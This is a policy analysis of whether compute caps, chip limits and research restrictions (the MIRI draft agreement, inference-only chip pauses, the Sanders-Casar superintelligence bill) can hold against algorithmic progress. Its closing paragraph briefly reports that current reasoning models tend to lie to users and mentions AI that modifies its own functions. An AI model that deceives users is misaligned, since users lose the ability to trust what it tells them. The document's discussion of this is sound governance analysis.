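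Finally, the dates apply only to someone who has to train the model. According to the same paper, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open-weight models are about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. If a developer releases the weights or someone steals them, the capability is available at once, whatever the training limit.

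### Who benefits from greater efficiency

Small groups do not necessarily catch up with large ones as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that efficiency gains widen access to existing capabilities and also let the developers with the most compute go further than anyone else. In the worked case, a company with 10²⁶ FLOP has 500 times as much compute as the owner of 16 chips. After 5.7 years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, the owner of the chips can do what the company does today. If the company uses the same improved methods with its original compute, its effective compute will also have grown 500-fold.

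Without a limit, the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, and governments have some years to prepare before it spreads. A ban on large runs shortens that time. If the largest legal run is 10²⁴ FLOP, it is only five times what 16 chips can do in a year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, the owner of those chips is about a year and a half behind the largest legal developer, and at 16× only seven months. A cap still delays the first appearance of the capability, but a government that relies on one can expect less notice from watching the companies that obey it.

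### Testing the limits in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that states ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total performance, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

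The first two columns of results below show how long a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today would stay above each training limit. The last column shows how soon officials would have to lower the hardware limit from 16 chips to one in order to keep the same margin of safety.

| Yearly rate | Falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | Falls to 10²² FLOP | Hardware limit falls to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
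| 3× | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |

The draft anticipates that its training limits will be revised. They are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it acknowledges that models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Some strong models are already close to that limit. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, developers could match gpt-oss-120B within the limit after about 18 months.

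States can lower a training limit by agreeing on a new number. Lowering the hardware limit is harder, because officials must find many more and much smaller groups of chips. The two limits also leave a gap from the start. Sixteen H100s complete 10²² FLOP, the largest training run that needs no approval, in about 18 days. In a year, their owner could secretly carry out a run 20 times that size, and inspectors who check only chips would not notice.

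Using the 3× rate, Scher and colleagues write that the size of cluster that states must monitor would shrink threefold each year, until consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute. The calculation supports their central point. At any of the four rates, the hardware limit cannot keep its original margin for even three years unless progress slows down. The agreement could still last longer than that, because it starts with a margin of 500. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no fixed limit in the table would hold for nearly that long.

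### How soon research limits become necessary

*The Closing Window* makes a stronger claim about timing, predicting that governments will need research limits after "a few months". This appears to conflict with the worked case, in which even a rate of 60× leaves a year and a half.

How long a compute limit holds depends partly on how far it is below the dangerous level. If a dangerous model takes only twice as much compute as the limit allows, the margin lasts about eight months when algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and three months when it improves 16× a year. A tenfold margin lasts about 25 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. Nobody can measure the margin in advance, because researchers cannot yet predict what a training run of a given size will produce. A government that sets its limit just below the current frontier may have only months, while one that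 sets it a hundred times lower probably has more than a year.

How long a compute limit holds also depends on what the government is trying to stop. If the aim is to keep one known capability away from small groups, the formula gives the time available. If the aim is to stop all progress, a compute limit isn't enough by itself, because the models developers can still legally train start to improve at once. At 6× a year, a legal training run after six months is equivalent to one that used about two and a half times as much compute at the start. For this second aim, "a few months" is a reasonable estimate.

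The paper describes two ways that more efficient training weakens a compute limit. Developers can train a dangerous model on monitored clusters without exceeding the permitted compute, and states can respond by lowering the threshold. Developers can also use small unmonitored clusters, where a lower threshold does not help because officials may not know that a run is taking place. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a dangerous model, and compute limits would no longer work.

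The paper rates algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, but considers failures of chip monitoring reversible. A government can search for missing chips, but it cannot make people forget a more efficient method. A limit can therefore last one year less for each year of research before it takes effect. At 3× a year, a government that waits two years starts with one-ninth of the margin. The paper concludes that governments should prepare early because they are unlikely to recognise when a limit has become unworkable. Its immediate proposals, such as tracking chips and keeping their supply chain concentrated, would be useful at any of the estimated rates.

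### Whether a pause could last ten years

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on training frontier models. Three of them describe it in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026), which Mint published in English. Chip factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These run existing models quickly but are impractical for training. Some would have a single approved model built into their circuits. As the new chips came into use, owners would retire the old ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

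If chip production continues, a limit on training runs can weaken even when neither side breaks it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries that both keep adding chips, so that total compute doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret when the pause begins, but less than six months after two years. In this model, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not as estimates, but the model still gives a good reason to control the production of chips as well as their use.

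Inference-only chips are not yet ready to replace current chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they will take one to four years. Some current chips designed for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be used for training without much effort, so new chips would have to be deliberately designed to perform poorly at training. If training efficiency triples each year, it would increase by a factor of 3 to 81 before the new chips were ready. During that time, states would still depend on inspectors to monitor the old chips.

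The case for a long pause depends on the size of frontier training runs. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Running 100,000 chips for five months uses about 42,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). Eichengreen and colleagues say that a model well beyond the frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The table shows when a hidden group of similar chips could, in one year, train a model that needs ten times as much compute as Astra, or about 420,000 chip-years.

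| Hidden chips | 3× | 6× | 16× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.3 years | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10,000 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

A ten-year pause therefore needs slower algorithmic progress than any of the four central estimates. If inspectors missed only 16 chips, the rate would have to stay below about 2.8× a year. If they missed 1,000, it would have to stay below 1.8×, and if they missed 10,000, below 1.5×.

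A stock of 1,000 chips could plausibly go undetected. At the 2025 price of H100s, the chips would cost about $31 million, and their servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts, a load that could pass for a medium-sized factory's. Fithian replies that chips leave long paper trails because companies that buy them want the tax deductions. This argument is good for chips that businesses buy legally, but weaker for smuggled chips, which *The Closing Window* singles out because they may leave no formal records, and for chips that governments buy before a pause and keep at military sites.

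Eichengreen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve, and that a pause might not last without a thorough count of existing chips. Their case is stronger if the pause itself slows algorithmic progress, which is plausible because researchers would gradually lose the chips on which they test new methods. However, they also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These preserves could sustain algorithmic progress, and any efficient training method found there could also be used on hidden chips, so the rules for the preserves would affect how long the pause could last.

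## Checking whether a compute limit also slows algorithmic research

The dates in the previous section are based on the assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate after a compute limit takes effect. This may be too pessimistic, because researchers test new methods on chips, and a limit that takes chips away could slow research as well as training runs. If the effect is large, a government that controls compute does not need a separate rule for research.

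The argument starts from how large developers test ideas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on how this works at Google. Researchers try many ideas in small models, repeat the promising ones at medium scale, and test the survivors in larger runs before adding them to the recipe for the next model. Each stage takes more compute than the one before. Under a strict limit, researchers could still try ideas in small models but could not find out which ones work in large models. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, which fits this account.

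A company with plenty of chips will use them even when fewer would do. A regulator can infer from high spending on experiments that they are worth their price to a rich developer, but a poorer one might learn nearly as much from smaller experiments.

### The compute behind 36 published methods

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop methods that later went into leading models. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would restrict research directly. He started with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail, and he included the earlier versions they built on. Together, these models gave him 36 pre-training innovations.

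For each one, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP for every model its authors trained, including those trained only for comparison. He recorded the speed of the hardware separately. The Transformer paper, for example, comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 could repeat that work in about 28 hours.

The table below uses his figures to count the methods that fall under different limits on total FLOP.

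| Limit on total FLOP | Methods within it, out of 36 | Methods from 2024 within it, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 18 | 0 |
| 10²² | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 8 |

Barnett gives two example caps, one at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and one at 8 H100s. Either would have ruled out only about half of the methods. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably don't slow it much in rival countries.

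Even the training limits in the MIRI draft would have restricted little of this research. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no approval for runs below 10²². Every method on the list took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and two-thirds took less than 10²². These totals combine all the runs in a paper, so the individual runs were smaller.

The eight methods from 2024, however, all took at least 10²¹ FLOP, and seven took more than 6 × 10²². Barnett has no hardware figures for any of them, so his finding that 13 of the 23 methods with known hardware figures fit within a cap of 8 H100s is based only on older methods.

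The compute used to develop new methods, excluding those that needed almost no FLOP, grew about 2.5 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1 times a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year, so cheaper compute cannot explain all of the growth. If both trends continue to 2028, the median method will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow research. But the trends reflect how much compute researchers used as it became more plentiful, and they may not have needed all of it.

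Nine of the 36 methods used negligible FLOP. Most of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so the trained model is identical and researchers don't need to train one to check. Some still require many chips because they spread a model across a large cluster. ZeRO, which divides up the data that each chip would otherwise store in full, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. PTD-P, which combines several ways of splitting a model, used the equivalent of about 485. A limit on the number of chips would affect such methods, even though a limit on total FLOP would not. Of the eight negligible-FLOP methods with a known hardware figure, five used at least twice the capacity of 8 H100s.

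Barnett's estimates cover only the experiments in the published papers. They leave out failed attempts, early exploration, later tests at larger scale and the earlier research on which each method builds, all of which could add a great deal of compute. The published experiments for all 36 methods used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost at most about $3 million to rent today. OpenAI spent more than $4 billion in 2024 on research and development compute outside its final training runs. Much of that paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, but a gap of more than a thousandfold suggests that papers report only a small part of the compute behind frontier methods.

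Barnett also could not sample methods that closed developers keep secret, and he left out post-training, where reasoning training has brought large gains. Companies also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, developed 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3. However, researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though they could have needed less.

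### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Barnett's count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. To judge how much a cap would slow algorithmic research, a regulator also needs to know how much each method helps, which can depend on the size of the training run.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of AI's algorithmic gains between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 over that period. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model or swap it for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

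Most components saved less than half of the compute. Their individual gains multiply to 21.7×, but the components together gave only 7.9× because their benefits overlap. Adding published estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) brings the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

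Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one item at a time and carries a memory forward. For each design they fitted a curve:

error above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

Error falls in proportion to C^(−α), where C is training compute and a larger α means a faster fall. In the experiments, α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. The measured advantage rose from 7.9× to 29× as the models improved.

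Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level that they use for 2023, the curves give these gains:

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data (the "Chinchilla" rule) | 3.7× |
| All the other changes included in this total | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a 20× gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a gain of roughly 32× from ten years of better hardware.

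The exact total is uncertain, partly because the largest experiments used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimate extends their curves to runs about 100,000 times larger. Even with the starting point held fixed, changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485× to almost 36,000×. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. But in all these variations, the first two changes in the table account for most of the gain.

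In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues looked for changes in α and found them negligible. They fitted equations to results published by many developers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs under similar conditions. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the effect exists, but the experiments were too small to establish its size at the frontier.

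Sanderson and colleagues use the same idea to sort individual methods. A compute-dependent method helps little or even does harm in small training runs, but helps a great deal in large ones. A compute-independent method saves a similar share of compute at every scale. From published results, they class the Transformer (a 20× to 50× gain) and mixture of experts (7× to 11×) as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods on their list give gains of less than 2×.

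They also trained language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Most of the methods concern attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each word to others in the text. A value below 1× in the table means the modified model took more compute than the unmodified one.

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention: relates each word to only some of the others | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
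| Multi-query attention: shares part of the calculation | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation: keeps the numbers in each layer in a steady range | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings: encode word order | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention: same calculation with less memory traffic | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

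These results support the distinction only weakly. The two compute-dependent methods improved with size but did not overtake the unmodified model. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half, though a compute-independent gain should not shrink with size. The experiments cover only two sizes, and training stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. The score for the larger model with sparse attention also looks inconsistent, because that model reached a lower error than the unmodified one and so should have scored above 1× by the paper's formula.

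The two studies also treat mixture of experts differently. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2×, while Sanderson and colleagues think the technique helps most in runs above 10²³ FLOP. A regulator who wrote either class into law today could not expect experts to agree on what belongs in it.

### What a small cluster can still discover

The Transformer is the most valuable method in the study by Gundlach and colleagues and one of the methods on Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop. A strict cap on compute would still have allowed its discovery but would have limited its benefit, because nobody could have trained a Transformer large enough to show its full advantage.

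A small cluster may even be enough to recognise a compute-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips several generations older than the H100. They could see the Transformer's advantage growing because it was already present in small models. A method that makes small models worse would be harder to recognise. Anyone who tested sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would probably have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that compute limits could therefore prevent people from finding such methods as well as using them.

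A developer with 16 H100s is not small in this sense. Those chips can complete about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, some 15 times the 2023 level in the table of gains, so the developer would get the full benefit of the Transformer. Under the cap, the developer would miss only the gains that appear in still larger runs.

If algorithmic progress is slower at small scale, a compute limit would last longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues for pre-training progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. At 1.5×, the 500-fold margin in the earlier example would last 15 years, compared with 5.7 years at 3×. But the slower rate is for runs much smaller than 16 H100s can complete in a year, so a regulator should not count on those extra years.

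Scarcity may also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of AI capability:

capability = quality of methods × compute

capability = the smaller of (quality of methods, compute) × compute

In the first model, better methods always help. In the second, an extreme case of compute-dependence, they help only until their quality reaches the level of available compute, and then progress stops unless compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the first model is wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for these results, which is that developers found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. A lasting compute limit would give developers reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

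Barnett expects the same shift, and such research need not be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that each 1% gain in speed in the NanoGPT speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labour, based on interviews with contributors. Nobody knows how many of these gains would carry over to a much larger model.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

If a laboratory loses most of its chips, it can hire more researchers, design each experiment more carefully and drop weak ideas sooner. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either slows research overall. At zero, laboratories need them in fixed proportions.

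Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ for AI research. Their main interest is in AI systems that do research, but the same number matters for a compute cap. They model research effort with a standard formula. In the version below, K is research compute and L is research labour, both measured relative to today, and the two have equal weight for the sake of illustration:

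effort = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what the formula predicts when a cap reduces research compute, using the formula's limiting forms at σ = 1 and σ = 0.

| σ | Effort with a tenth of the compute | Effort with a hundredth | Researchers needed to offset the loss of nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 35% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 10 times as many |
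| 0 | 10% | 1% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu get estimates near both ends of this range. They use 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to look at how the mix of compute and staff changed as prices changed. Their first specification treats compute as a simple quantity and gives σ = 2.58. Their second replaces that quantity with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of a frontier model, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

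Both specifications use the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling relative to wages. If companies respond to a lower price by buying so much more compute that their total spending on it rises, compute is replacing labour. The other uses the price of an experiment near the frontier, which was rising faster than wages because frontier models were growing so fast. If companies spend a larger share on something that is becoming more expensive, they probably cannot do without it.

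The data cannot show which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two figures use different definitions, but the gap between them shows how uncertain the amount of research compute is.

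The high estimate is also implausible for a severe cap. With σ = 2.58 and equal weights, the formula predicts that a laboratory with no chips would keep about a third of its research effort. Such a laboratory could produce theory but could not test a training method. Substitution must become harder at some point as compute falls, and data from companies that were rapidly buying chips cannot show where.

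Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the estimates inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds "mixed evidence" on whether limited compute would slow research done by AI.

Even if the low estimate is right, a cap might not slow research. In the second specification, the number of frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to the compute used in a frontier training run. If a cap reduces both by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, and researchers can run as many experiments as before near the new legal maximum. They would learn less about very large models, but progress on models of the permitted size might continue at the old pace. A cap would slow research more if it reduced research compute by a larger factor than it reduced the largest legal run.

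The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which research teams are randomly assigned different amounts of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A regulator with the power to request information from developers could start with this survey, though managers who expect a compute cap would have a reason to exaggerate their need for chips.

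### A rule of thumb for judging a cap

A compute cap stops a method if testing it takes more chips at once than the cap allows, or if its benefit appears only in training runs that the cap forbids. If the experiments fit under the cap, the cap delays the method when they take months or years to finish, but makes little difference when they take days.

To estimate the delay from a limit on the number of chips, a regulator can take the earlier formula for the number of chips in a training run and solve it for time. The result is how long the experiments take on the permitted chips.

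The next table applies this to 16 H100s. The last column assumes that failed and unreported experiments took nine times as much compute as the published ones, which is a guess.

| Method | Published experiments | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| FlashAttention | 27 hours | 11 days |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 190 days | 5.2 years |
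| Multi-token prediction: trains a model to predict several words at once | 1.9 years | 19 years |

The calculation assumes that the experiments can run on 16 chips, but some methods need more. The table below also covers those methods, and compares the chip limit with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Kind of method | Example | Ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
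| Improves small models | Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings | Untouched | Untouched |
| Does the same calculation faster on one server | FlashAttention | Untouched | Untouched |
| Coordinates many chips | ZeRO, PTD-P | Untouched | Mostly stopped |
| Takes a series of fairly large tests | Chinchilla rule | Untouched | Delayed by months or years |
| Works in small models but is worth more in large ones | Transformer | Discovery untouched, benefit limited | Discovery untouched, benefit limited |
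| Helps only in runs above the cap | No confirmed public example | Stopped | Stopped |

The last row may matter more than the lack of examples suggests, because only the largest developers could find such methods and they have little reason to publish them. A cap therefore slows research aimed at models beyond the current frontier the most and has the least effect on methods that work on a few chips, the kind that would help someone train a dangerous model in secret. A government worried mainly about hidden clusters would have to restrict research on those methods directly or accept that its compute limit will become less effective.

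## Defining which AI research a rule covers

A government that wants to restrict research directly has to tell researchers what they may not do, ideally in advance. Existing rules and proposals do this in four ways. MIRI's draft agreement lists research subjects, and US policy on dangerous biology lists experiments. A bill in Congress would ban artificial superintelligence, whatever research leads to it. The EU AI Act mostly does not regulate research until a developer puts a product on the market.

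### Four test cases

Applying each rule to the same four cases makes the differences between the rules easier to see. The cases are a faster way of doing a known calculation, a safety method, a field of safety research and a theorem.

FlashAttention, introduced by Dao, Fu and colleagues in *FlashAttention* (2022), makes a Transformer run faster without changing its output. It splits the attention step into blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory, so the chip spends less time moving intermediate results to and from slower memory. In the paper's tests, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with earlier software. FlashAttention saves chip-hours but not FLOP, because it recalculates some numbers instead of storing them and so does slightly more arithmetic than the standard method.

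Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, described an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to earn high scores from that model. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Part of the motivation was safety, since people can often recognise good behaviour they cannot define in a formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.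 OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its answers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. They did this work for safety reasons, but Fu, Dao and colleagues then used small tests based on it to design an alternative to attention in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022).

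In 1983, the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a theorem about finding the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function. With ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill, the guaranteed error after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Nesterov proved that a method with a kind of momentum achieves 1/t². Cutting the guaranteed error a hundredfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps with the ordinary method but 10 times as many with Nesterov's. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, whose error surface is not a simple bowl, but standard machine learning software includes versions of his method.

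### Listing forbidden subjects

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts research that would bring artificial superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The version by Scher and colleagues lists four categories of restricted research, while the version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, lists five.

| Subject | Version by Scher and colleagues | Website version |
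|---|---|---|
| General training methods | Those that significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed | Any that improve frontier models or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI |
| Distributed training | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or that evade the compute thresholds | All distributed methods, and methods suited to widely available hardware |
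| AI other than machine learning | No separate category, but restricted if it would lead towards superintelligence | All of it |
| Chip manufacturing | Advances in making AI chips or their components | The same |
| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" make the first version look much narrower, but in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". This broader wording fits their purpose better, because ten improvements that each save 20% of the compute together reduce it by a factor of more than nine, even though none of them is dramatic. A rule limited to dramatic improvements might still catch most of the progress at the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues attribute the bulk of past gains to two changes. It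 would catch much less of the progress on small clusters, where minor improvements make up a larger share of the gains.

The chip categories have no such qualifiers. Scher and colleagues include them because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide. But these categories describe the ordinary business of companies such as Nvidia. They would also seem to cover the inference-only chips that Eichengreen and colleagues want factories to make during a pause, if those chips were faster or more efficient than today's.

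Article VIII allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Officials cannot tell from an application's name whether research on it meets that condition. Machine translation would have looked like a specific task in 2017, when research on it produced the Transformer. Online commenters on the draft have suggested more concrete tests. Researchers might have to declare one narrow task in advance, or show that their system depends on knowledge of its field. Officials could also restrict any system that works well when other researchers apply it to a different field. That test would have covered the Transformer, but only after people had tried it on speech and images.

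The draft also creates a Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, to classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available for the division to review. They must prevent prohibited research, and may not assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Article VIII does not put any subject in either class, so a researcher who read only the treaty could not tell whether a new training method needed monitoring or was banned.

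### Listing experiments

Biologists have more experience with research restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited a few especially dangerous experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

The White House science office issued a policy in May 2024 on dual-use research, whose results can do good or harm. A project belongs in the policy's main category if it involves an organism or toxin within a defined set, researchers can reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, and someone could misuse the results to cause significant harm. The nine outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible or harder for standard tests to detect. The lead researcher makes the first assessment, the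 institution reviews it, and the funding agency must approve a plan to reduce the risk. Work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential gets a stricter review.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease agent more harmful or easier to transmit. The order also gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It lists seven outcomes but no organisms, and it applies to work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves one of those outcomes, so an unexpected result can bring a project under the rule. Many biologists could tell that the 2024 policy didn't cover their work by looking up their organism, but under the order they have to estimate how dangerous their results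 might be.

An AI version could, for example, require review of any experiment that researchers expect to cut training compute by at least a fifth or to make training possible across scattered clusters. This improves on a list of subjects because reviewers would assess one planned project rather than a whole field. But AI research has no equivalent of the list of organisms. A dangerous virus is dangerous even in a small laboratory, whereas researchers find many new AI methods on small models that are harmless. A rule limited to large models would miss the speedrun experiments that produced Muon, while a rule covering models of every size would apply to student projects.

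The biology rules also depend mostly on federal grants for enforcement. A laboratory that ignores them can lose its funding. AI companies pay for frontier research themselves, so a government would need a new law with its own penalties to bind them.

### Banning a result

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either AI that does better than people at most mental work or AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind, and individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

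The sponsors narrowed the definition shortly before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The later announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The earlier wording could have covered a model that only equals people at many kinds of office work. Neither announcement specifies whether "human" means an average adult or an expert, or how to count domains.

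A definition like this cannot be applied to a research proposal, because developers find out what a system can do by building and testing it, when they may already have broken the law. The bill therefore adds rules that take effect earlier. Stan reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

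The pause would not cover research on smaller models. If it lasted two years and methods improved 3× a year, a training run just below the threshold at the end of the pause would be equivalent to a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. This ban could cover far too much. Scher and colleagues note that current models, especially reasoning models, tend to lie to users despite their developers' efforts, so on a strict reading the ban on deceptive systems could apply to products already on the market. Casar has said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI.

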